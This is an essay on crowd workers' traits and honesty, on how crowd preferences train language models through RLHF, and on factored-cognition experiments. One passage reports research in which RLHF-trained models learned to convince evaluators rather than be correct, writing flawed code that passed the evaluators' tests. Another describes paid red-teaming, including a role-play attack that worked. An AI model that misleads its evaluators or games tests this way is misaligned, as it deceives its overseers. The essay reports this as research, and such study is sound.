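Practice also made some answers less informative. One question on a popular test of careful thinking is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci found that workers who had done more studies scored higher on the familiar version of this test, but not on less familiar questions of the same type. They had apparently remembered the answers rather than become better at resisting a tempting mistake. Michał Białek and Gordon Pennycook reported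 in 2018 that the test still predicted people's performance on other tasks after they had seen it several times, so the damage may be limited.

In 2015 Chandler and colleagues reported that the effects in 12 experiments were markedly smaller when the same people did them again, between a few days and a month later. The drop was particularly large when people got a different version of the experiment the second time. For instance, somebody who has already read the disease problem in terms of lives saved may recognise it when they see it worded in terms of deaths.

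Experience like this is useful for labeling photographs, but it is a problem for a requester who wants a first reaction. It is another way the people who did most of the tasks differed from Ought's stateless H.

### Who the workers were

In the 2010 survey by Paolacci and colleagues, 47% of workers were from the United States and 34% from India. Workers were concentrated in these two countries partly because Amazon then let them withdraw cash only in dollars or rupees. Those elsewhere had to spend their earnings in Amazon's shop. By 2018, an estimated 75% of workers were from the United States and 16% from India.

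Mechanical Turk workers were younger, better educated, less religious, more liberal and more often underemployed than the general population, according to *Understanding Mechanical Turk* (Paolacci and Chandler, 2014). Across five early studies of 2,896 workers in total, the median age was 30, and women made up 55% of those who stated their gender. Most had household or personal incomes of around $30,000 a year or less, though a few reported more than $100,000.

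Workers described themselves consistently, at least when they had no reason to lie. Of the 207 people who took part in exactly two of those five studies, only one changed an answer about gender, age, education or income between the two. Workers were less reliable when a study admitted only people with a particular trait, as the work on misrepresentation had shown.

In *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz found that American workers were often more representative of the country than the students and local volunteers in most published political science experiments, but less representative than professional internet panels or national random samples. Berinsky and colleagues also repeated several published experiments with these workers and got similar results.

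How much the differences matter depends on what a requester wants to infer. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either liberal or conservative, and that 60% of liberals and 30% of conservatives support some policy. If liberals make up 40% of the public but 65% of the workers who answer a survey, measured support will be 49.5%, when the true figure is 42%.

Now suppose the requester wants to know how much a newspaper article changes people's minds. If it raises support by 10 points among both liberals and conservatives, she will measure 10 points whoever is in her sample. But if it raises support by 15 points among liberals and lowers it by 5 among conservatives, support will rise by 8 points among the workers but would rise by only 3 among the public. An experiment on an unusual sample gives the right answer for everyone else only if the groups within it respond in the same way, or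 if the requester corrects for the sample's different makeup.

A researcher whose sample has too few conservatives can partly correct for this by asking workers about their politics and giving the conservatives' answers more weight. This assumes that conservatives who took surveys for a few cents thought like conservatives who didn't, which is hard to check.

The Stroop effect appears in almost everyone who can read, so a sample with too many young liberals does little harm to studies of it. The bias matters more when workers judge whether a joke is offensive or a punishment is fair, and the same problem arises when companies use people's judgements to train language models. A system meant to learn human values from Mechanical Turk would have learned the values of its workers, who were disproportionately young, secular and educated and lived mostly in two countries. The workers who did the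 most tasks would have had the most influence.

### Private rolls of a die

Surveys can show what workers think is right, but a requester also needs to know whether they lie when lying would earn them money and nobody is watching. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced a simple way to measure this. Each person rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, because anyone could have rolled the highest-paying number. But a large group of honest people would report each number about equally often, so researchers can estimate the overall amount of lying from how far the reports differ from that pattern.

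In the original laboratory experiment, about 39% of people appeared completely honest, and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others told a smaller lie, claiming a good number but not the best one, perhaps to seem honest.

Siddharth Suri, Daniel Goldstein and Winter Mason reported a similar experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2011. They paid each worker 25 cents, plus 25 cents for every spot on the die. A worker who rolled a one could turn 50 cents into $1.75 by claiming a six. A later estimate put the median worker's earnings at $2 an hour, and at that rate the extra $1.25 would have taken more than half an hour to earn.

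Honest reports of die rolls would have averaged 3.5. The 175 workers' reports averaged 3.91, higher than chance would likely produce, and included too few ones and twos. The average would have been about the same if 16% of workers had claimed a six whatever they rolled and the rest had told the truth. More workers than that probably lied, but by smaller amounts, as people had in the laboratory.

The researchers then asked 232 other workers to report 30 rolls each. This made individual lies easier to detect, because an honest worker could easily roll one six but practically never 30 in a row. The average reported roll fell to 3.57, which over 30 rolls is about two spots more per worker than the 105 expected from honest reports. Only three of the 232 workers reported clearly implausible totals, and only one claimed a six every time.

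The obvious explanation is fear of being caught, but people may also want to think of themselves as honest, which is easier after overstating a single roll than after telling 30 separate lies. Both explanations fit what economists have found in people generally. The workers seem to have lied no more than the laboratory subjects, though the comparison is rough because the amounts at stake and the rules differed.

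Anonymity may still have made workers somewhat less honest than they would have been face to face. When economists ran the same honesty task in a laboratory and online, people cheated more in the most anonymous settings. In another experiment, this one on Mechanical Turk, workers who first swore on their honour to tell the truth told about 27% fewer big lies, but the oath did not change how many of them shirked.

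A requester could reasonably expect most workers to be honest about most things, and a minority to cheat for a small gain if it was safe. In a system with thousands of steps, that minority would have many opportunities. But the die experiment was a favourable test of conscience in one respect, because every worker who lied knew she was lying.

### Work that hides its purpose

A worker can also do harm without knowing it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned about this in *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008), when the platform was three years old. He argued that when a program cuts a job into small enough pieces, the people who do the pieces lose the chance to judge whether the job is right. By contrast, someone who takes a job with a tobacco company knows what the company sells and can decide whether to work there, and even a conscripted soldier has some idea of what his work is for.

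The following year, in *Work the new digital sweatshops* (Zittrain, 2009), he imagined the Iranian government paying workers to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens. The example became well known. He estimated the cost at $17,000 per protester. At one cent per task, and ignoring Amazon's fee, that would pay for 1.7 million tasks, so workers would have to compare a demonstrator with about 42 faces for each cent. That was low pay even for Mechanical Turk, but a government could narrow the search by age, sex and city. Face recognition software has since removed the need for workers in this job.

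The worker in Zittrain's example sees some faces and picks out the one that matches, and nothing she does looks wrong. Elisabeth Oppenheimer's *Life in a clickshop* (2010), a post on Zittrain's project blog, describes how a group called the Extraordinaries used the same kind of comparison to help families after the earthquake in Haiti. The group collected news photographs of people in the country, asked families for pictures of missing relatives, and had volunteers look for matches.

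Some people had already served a stranger's purposes without knowing it. Zittrain describes how spammers got past captchas, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove that they are human. The spammers offered free pornography to anyone who first typed in a word. That word was a captcha from a website where the spammer wanted to post, and he used the visitor's answer to get in.

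Zittrain didn't think this kind of work should stop. He suggested that organisations should have to disclose what the work was for, and that people should be able to opt out. He also wanted workers to be able to take their reputations to other platforms and to contact one another. Disclosure would help with an ordinary company that has little to hide, but a secret police force would lie about the work's purpose, and the worker would have no way to find out.

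It is also unclear how many workers would have used the information. Oppenheimer and her colleagues asked workers about their preferences and found that the workers disliked creating spam and that a majority, "though not an overwhelming one", liked to know what a project was for. In the experiment on tumour cells, knowing the purpose had also made only a small difference to how many workers took part.

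### Asking workers to misuse another task

Researchers have also tested how workers respond to requests that do look wrong. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) describes experiments with 1,140 workers. The researchers posted a task that sent workers to a second task, which appeared to belong to another requester. Both tasks belonged to the researchers, and any private data in them was fake.

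In the neutral version, workers only had to complete the second task and come back, and 73.8% did. When the researchers asked them to bring back information that was plainly made up, 62.1% did, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the information looked like somebody's real financial details, only 32.8% brought it back.

About two-thirds of workers did not take what looked like private data, but about a quarter would have dropped out of any version of the task. If the groups were otherwise alike, 44% of the workers who would have completed the neutral task took the data, and the rest declined. The researchers didn't find out why people dropped out. Some may have objected on moral grounds, while others may have feared for their accounts or suspected a trap. The experiment had no comparison group from outside the platform, so it is not evidence that workers were less scrupulous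 than other people. In a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), about a third of workers were again willing to help.

In a second set of experiments, workers were asked to give a particular answer in someone else's task, which was to read a handwritten word. When the answer was obviously wrong, many workers dropped out. Of those who stayed, only 28% gave the wrong answer, and the rest ignored the instruction and typed the word they saw. When the handwriting was hard to read and the suggested answer was plausible, workers were as willing to take part as in the neutral version, and the suggestion became the most common answer.

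These results fit Zittrain's argument well. Many workers resisted when they could see that something was wrong, either by leaving or by quietly doing the job properly. They cooperated when nothing looked wrong, and there is no reason to think the workers who cooperated had worse values than those who refused.

A refusal also did little to stop the requester. If 44% of otherwise willing workers will do a harmful task, the requester needs to reach a little over twice as many people. Stealing data takes only one willing worker. If five workers see the same private document, and each has a one-in-three chance of agreeing to pass it on, the chance that at least one will agree is 87%. Lasecki and colleagues point out that requesters have to balance this risk against the more reliable answers they get by asking more people.

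One defence against dishonest workers is to divide a sensitive task so that no worker sees enough to misuse it. For example, a person's postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States, but each is fairly harmless alone. A requester could have three workers copy out one item each, and none of them would learn who the person was. But none of them could tell whether the requester was updating a hospital's records or compiling a list of people to harass, so dividing the task also prevents honest workers from noticing when they should refuse.

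Lasecki and colleagues suggest relying on trustworthy workers to raise the alarm, perhaps by showing them a task before the rest of the crowd. This could protect an honest requester from bad workers, but it would not protect anybody from a bad requester, because the warnings would go to that requester.

People who know what their work is for can sometimes influence whether it continues. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Intercept reported the following year that Google had also used crowd workers for the project, hired through a company called Figure Eight, who labelled objects in images without knowing who would benefit. Some of them may have felt as strongly about drone warfare as the employees who signed the letter,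 but they could not act on those views because they were given only images and a request to label them.

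## Crowd judgements as the training signal for language models

Workers who helped train language models had more influence than the crowd workers on Project Maven, because the developers wanted their opinions and trained the model to satisfy them. A worker typically read two answers from a model to the same question and picked the better one, which developers call a preference comparison.

### From a worker's choice to a model's objective

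Suppose a model writes two answers to a question about how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and a worker prefers the first. Training needs far more judgements like this than workers can supply. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model on two million of its own answers but bought at most about 60,000 human choices for each task.

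To fill the gap, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what workers would choose. It reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a worker will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the scores are equal, it gives A a 50% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

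At first the scores are more or less arbitrary. For each comparison, the training software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the worker's choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 if the worker picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The software adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty. If 73 out of 100 workers pick A, the total penalty is smallest when A scores about one point more than B.

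The developers then train the language model itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although no human is involved at this stage. What the model learns to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)]

where x is the question and y is the answer. The probability that the model now gives this answer is π(y|x), and π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training. The second term holds the model close to its earlier behaviour, and a larger β holds it more tightly.

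Without that term, the model can drift towards odd answers that score well only because the reward model has never seen anything like them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, deliberately trained some models too hard against a reward model. People liked the summaries better at first, then less as training continued, until they were less likely to prefer summaries with higher scores.

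### How a small bias grows

If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer y to a prompt x ends up proportional to π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) · e<sup>r/β</sup>, where π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this training, r is the reward learned from workers' judgements, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π<sub>0</sub>. A slight bias that workers share can therefore become a large bias in the model when β is small, because adding δ to the reward of a favoured answer multiplies its odds against an unfavoured one by e<sup>δ/β</sup>.

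Suppose a model can word an answer confidently or cautiously, and at first does each half the time. The two versions are equally good, but workers lean slightly towards the confident one. If the reward model learns their preference exactly, these are the shares of confident answers after ideal training:

| Workers who prefer the confident version | Confident answers after training, β = 0.1 | Confident answers after training, β = 0.05 |
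|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. Real training falls short of the ideal, so the actual shift would be smaller but in the same direction. A preference that is hard to notice in any one worker can become something the model does nearly every time.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than biases that workers share. Suppose careful workers prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, and then a third of the workforce starts clicking at random. The better answer now wins 70% of comparisons, and its lead in the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.85. It still scores higher, so training pushes the model towards it. Buying more comparisons reduces the effect of random clicks, but a shared bias remains and is only estimated more precisely.

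Ziegler and colleagues encountered a bias shared by their labellers when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from the company Scale AI read four summaries at a time and chose the best. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. The labellers liked the first three sentences of the original even better.

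The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is a safe way to be accurate. They found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The copying model's accuracy doesn't explain why the human summaries lost so heavily. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, in which case the model had learned to suit labellers who were rushing.

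### How the early projects chose their labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, responded by hiring labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms instead of Mechanical Turk, and paying them by the hour. New labellers did paid practice comparisons and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

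Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar arrangement for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors by testing how well candidates recognised sensitive content, handled it in their own writing and agreed with the researchers' rankings. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, and ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons from one reading of the question.

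Anthropic relied more on the crowd. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited American Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters label to chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. About 20 people soon accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read some of their conversations and kept the workers who wrote well, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They also hired people through Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers were faster and supplied about 80% of the final datasets.

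Even Anthropic's project departed somewhat from the view of workers as function calls. The researchers talked to their regular workers on Slack every day and raised pay when workers reported that some models were slow to reply.

The agreement rates from these projects show how noisy the judgements were:

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labellers and researchers | 46% | 25% |
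| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with one another | About 60% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and researchers | 77% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other labellers, hired without the test | 77.3% | 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | Workers and researchers | About 63% | 50% |

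If every comparison had a right answer and people erred independently, 63% agreement would fit judges who were each right about 75% of the time, and 77% agreement would fit judges who were right 87% of the time. The tasks were different, though, so the gap between Anthropic's workers and OpenAI's contractors can't be attributed to the workers alone. Open-ended conversations are probably harder to agree about than short summaries. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually difficult.

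Some of the disagreement came from people missing things or applying different standards. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, though discussion can also make people conform. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually bought only one label per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

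High agreement with researchers shows that labellers have learned the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this for summaries, because they defined a good summary as one they themselves would judge good. They warned that this approach would be inappropriate where people disagree about how a model should behave, and said that developers should then hire people from the groups the model affects.

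### Leaving "helpful" and "harmless" to the workers

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They wanted to test a training method, not to define good behaviour, and they hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller set they had checked closely. They made an exception for honesty, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warning them on a linked page of instructions that the model invented websites and that they should be suspicious of any link.

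Workers often preferred answers with broken links. Clicking a link is one of the easiest ways to check a fact, but it takes time, and Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so workers had an incentive to skip it.

The workers' random errors averaged out in the finished reward model, but a weakness they shared remained. The model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did, although it was trained on the workers' choices. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people. But it made three mistakes with high confidence, each time scoring a fluent, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In one, about American presidential elections, the higher-scoring answer put the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250. The correct figures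 are 538 and 270. People had written these test answers, so they may have been unlike anything in the training data.

Detailed instructions can cause a bias of their own. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

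Their labellers were also told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers considered truthfulness and harmlessness more important, but had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request. The preferences that paid labellers report therefore depend partly on what their employer has told them to value.

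Still, the method worked well by the labellers' own standard. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and labellers who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. When the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for labellers in the training group. The models had learned preferences that these labellers shared, though all the labellers had been hired through the same few channels.

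### Paying workers to attack a model

To teach a model to avoid harm, Anthropic also needed examples of harmful answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 Americans, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk, to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and the researchers deliberately didn't define "harmful".

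Workers made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. They were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Unlike most Mechanical Turk workers, they knew what the work was for, and many said they enjoyed it.

The researchers then had three reviewers from Upwork read 1,000 of the conversations and rate, from 0 to 4, how successful each attack was. The raters often disagreed, even about whether the chatbot had said something bad. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

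Some of this may be a matter of taste, but some was due to a lack of knowledge. A worker who got the chatbot to explain how to make a bomb usually could not tell whether the instructions would work. Payment by the task also encouraged shortcuts. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a particular letter, for some group, and changed only the group and the letter. In their own informal attacks, the researchers found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was successful, a method missing from the workers' data.

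The workers' choices were still useful. Models that Anthropic trained on them became harder to attack as they got larger. The hardest to attack was a system that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful, often because those replies were evasive. An evasive reply is unlikely to offend anyone, so a reward model trained to avoid harm will score it highly even if it doesn't help the person asking.

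### Judging how an answer looks

Similar problems had come up when researchers used workers to evaluate text instead of to train models. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer examined 45 papers on computer-written stories, poems and other open-ended text. They found that the vast majority left out crucial details of how they had used Mechanical Turk, so a reader couldn't tell how far to trust the ratings. The researchers also had English teachers rate text for comparison. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites their study as a case where it took experts to distinguish human writing from a model's. It also cites Clark and colleagues' finding that Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content.

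Confident wording affects how people judge content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this with model-written answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People rated the answers and marked errors in them. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected how they judged errors. Overall ratings reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive, as the calculation above would predict.

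*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves. The experiments compared models before and after this training, using tasks with known answers and evaluators who had limited time. On programming problems, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their code was also less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

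These models became deceptive under the ordinary training procedure, without anyone intending it. Earlier experiments had used rewards that researchers designed to be easy to exploit. An evaluator who approves a wrong answer rewards whatever made it look right. If a model can learn to give convincing answers more easily than correct ones, training will favour convincing answers, and the evaluators' ratings will keep rising.

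Workers' errors are a bigger problem in RLHF than in labelling photographs, because training steadily moves the model towards answers that people misjudge. A labeller who was accurate on the original model's answers may be much less accurate on the new ones. Photographs don't change in response to a labeller's habits, so an accuracy rate measured last week still applies today.

### Whose preferences the model learns

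When there is no correct answer, the model learns the preferences of whoever did the labelling. InstructGPT's labellers mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. Equal numbers were Filipino and Bangladeshi, and slightly fewer were American. Ouyang and colleagues say the model follows the preferences of a specific group rather than "human values". They include their own preferences because they wrote the labelling instructions. Their customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the questions.

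*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to public opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States, on subjects from abortion to automation. Some models trained with human feedback leaned left. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

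One possible reason is the labellers' age. In Anthropic's own surveys, only two of the 115 general workers who replied were 65 or older, and none of the 28 regular workers who replied was over 54. But Santurkar and colleagues didn't trace opinions back to individual labellers, and a model also absorbs opinions from the enormous amount of text it reads before feedback training.

Recruiting more widely would help, as long as developers also record who said what. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tried this with 1,500 crowd workers from many countries, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted models to behave. They then rated models' answers, often on controversial subjects. A code links each rating to the person's profile, so researchers can check, for example, whether low ratings for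 an answer about religion come from people in general or from people of one faith. The dataset leaves out everyone who doesn't speak English.

Recruiting a diverse group of labellers does not make a model reflect their range of views if the training method keeps only the majority's view. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to a moral question and 40% prefer another. Ideal training with β = 0.05 makes the model give the majority's answer more than 99.9% of the time, by the earlier calculation, even though the minority's choices were also in the data. A reward score, like an average rating, also does not show whether people lean mildly one way or are split into two opposed camps.

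Ouyang and colleagues had only one label for most of their comparisons, so they often couldn't tell where their labellers disagreed. They suggest collecting several labels for each comparison and giving extra weight to the people a text affects most, such as members of a minority it describes. Another option is to train a model to predict how different groups would answer, and let users or developers choose among the groups. In jury learning, for example, the developer specifies the make-up of a panel and the software predicts how its members would vote.

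These methods keep information that a single score discards, and I expect that to be worth the extra cost for moral and political questions.

They don't settle who should choose the panel or how much weight each group deserves. They are also less suited to factual questions, such as the number of electors, where a model doesn't need to agree with a group that is wrong.

### After the anonymous crowd

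The market had moved away from anonymous crowds well before Mechanical Turk closed. According to TechRepublic, many of the platform's newer rivals focus more on training and evaluating AI and on feedback from specialists. A chemist, for example, can judge whether a recipe for a dangerous substance would work, an ability Ganguli and colleagues could not assume their workers had.

Changing suppliers doesn't guarantee that each task goes to someone qualified to do it. In a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey included many kinds of data work, so the figure may be lower among highly paid experts.

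The best evidence that working more closely with labellers helps comes from OpenAI's two summarisation projects. The first produced models that copied from the source text. The second, with trained labellers and regular feedback, produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after allowing for length. The researchers also checked that these models weren't simply copying. But the second project also used larger models and collected its data in batches, so better labelling can't explain all of the improvement. The reward model was also still biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

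Developers have also replaced some human judgements with a model's. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to judge which of two answers was less harmful. Human workers still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A model doesn't get tired or rush. Anyone can also read and dispute the principles, which was impossible with the unstated standards of 20 prolific workers.

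An AI judge that rates millions of answers will tend to repeat its mistakes, and training amplifies consistent mistakes. Using written principles also shifts the choice of values from the workers to whoever writes the principles. When an answer can be checked, developers can test whether an AI judge is more accurate than a person. On a contested moral question, a high score shows only that the trained model's answers fit the judge's interpretation of the principles.

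## Experiments on long reasoning built from short contributions

Some answers are too long or too hard for a worker to read two of them and tell which is better. Factored cognition, which splits the work into small questions, is meant for such cases. Several research groups have tried it, or something close to it, with people since 2018, but few used an anonymous crowd. Most used volunteers, their own staff or annotators they had trained, who were probably more careful than the average Mechanical Turk worker.

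### Programmers in relay

In autumn 2018, Ben Goldhaber and researchers at Ought had programmers solve problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second programmer, who hadn't seen this work before, then continued it for ten minutes, and others followed in the same way until someone's program produced the right answer.

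The 103 players were volunteers. They started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of total work. The organisers thought one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which makes the relay look very inefficient. But they cautioned that they had not run a controlled comparison with solo work, and that players might have improved with practice. Also, 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, and so received at most 50 minutes of work. A person working alone might not have solved them in that time either.

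The longest chain had 41 players, who were trying to count certain numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program wrongly recorded a number's first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it was probably one reason the chain failed. The players spent almost seven hours on the problem in total, but each had at most ten minutes to understand a large program and find the faulty line.

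Players had to plan the work as well as do it, as workers did in Turkomatic. Ten minutes was enough for a well-defined task but often too short to work out what to do next. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began labelling their notes so that others could tell which parts to skip, and they spent some turns only tidying up.

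### Judging one step of an argument

Each relay player received everything earlier players had written. In an experiment published in 2020, Ought avoided this by asking people to judge a single step of an argument without seeing the other steps.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that the employee could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The employee supported it with four smaller claims: that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Under each smaller claim, the employee put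 short quotations from the review. Another person who had read the review then added quotations that might count against any step of the argument.

This claim tree has five steps to judge. For each of four steps, a judge who hadn't read the review saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. For the fifth, a judge had to assume that all four smaller claims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the procedure rejected the main claim.

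The judges came from a small pool and some contributed many hours, so they were more like regular staff than one-time workers. Many judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who said it had affected them.

Ought had enough judgements for 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, which Ought calls depth 2, the procedure accepted only ten of the 24 true claims (a recall of 0.42), but it also accepted just one false claim (a precision of 0.91). It was right about 34 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

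The researchers chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. The settings determined how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the result had to be. Other choices gave worse results:

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest estimate is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Nearly the lowest estimate is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
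| The 25th percentile of the estimates is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The median estimate is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With either of the last two settings, four in ten of the accepted claims were false. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. The procedure therefore did better when one very sceptical judge could block a step than when it followed the typical judge. Majority voting would not have corrected this bias, because most judges shared it.

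Recall was low partly because one weak step was enough to reject a claim. The trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges passed each sound step about 81% of the time, independently of the others, 42% of the true claims would be accepted. Longer arguments would need much more reliable judgements at each step.

Ought examined nine false claims that the procedure had accepted when the 25th percentile had to be above 50%. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that some key evidence was missing. In eight, at least one step was too complex, and seven had both problems. The claim about the film banned in China was one of the nine. The reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statements. The four smaller claims seemed to support the main one but left out what exactly the reviewer was pleased about. The person adding counter-evidence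 couldn't point out this omission because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

Short quotations could also mislead judges when the evidence against a false claim was scattered through the review. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Its supporting quotations described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as a reader of the whole review could tell from details such as one character having graduated from college. It was hard to fit enough of those details into the 200 characters allowed.

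Ought suggested letting people explain their objections in words and breaking complex steps into simpler ones. Breaking up the steps would produce larger trees, and more true claims would be rejected unless judges became more reliable on the simpler steps. The experiment doesn't show whether they would. A version without the layer of smaller claims, with quotations placed directly under the main claim, reached an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought could not show that the extra layer had made a real difference.

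### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI applied the same idea to whole novels. Ordinary software cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. OpenAI paid trained labellers by the hour to write example summaries and choose between the model's attempts. Many of them had worked on the company's earlier summarising project.

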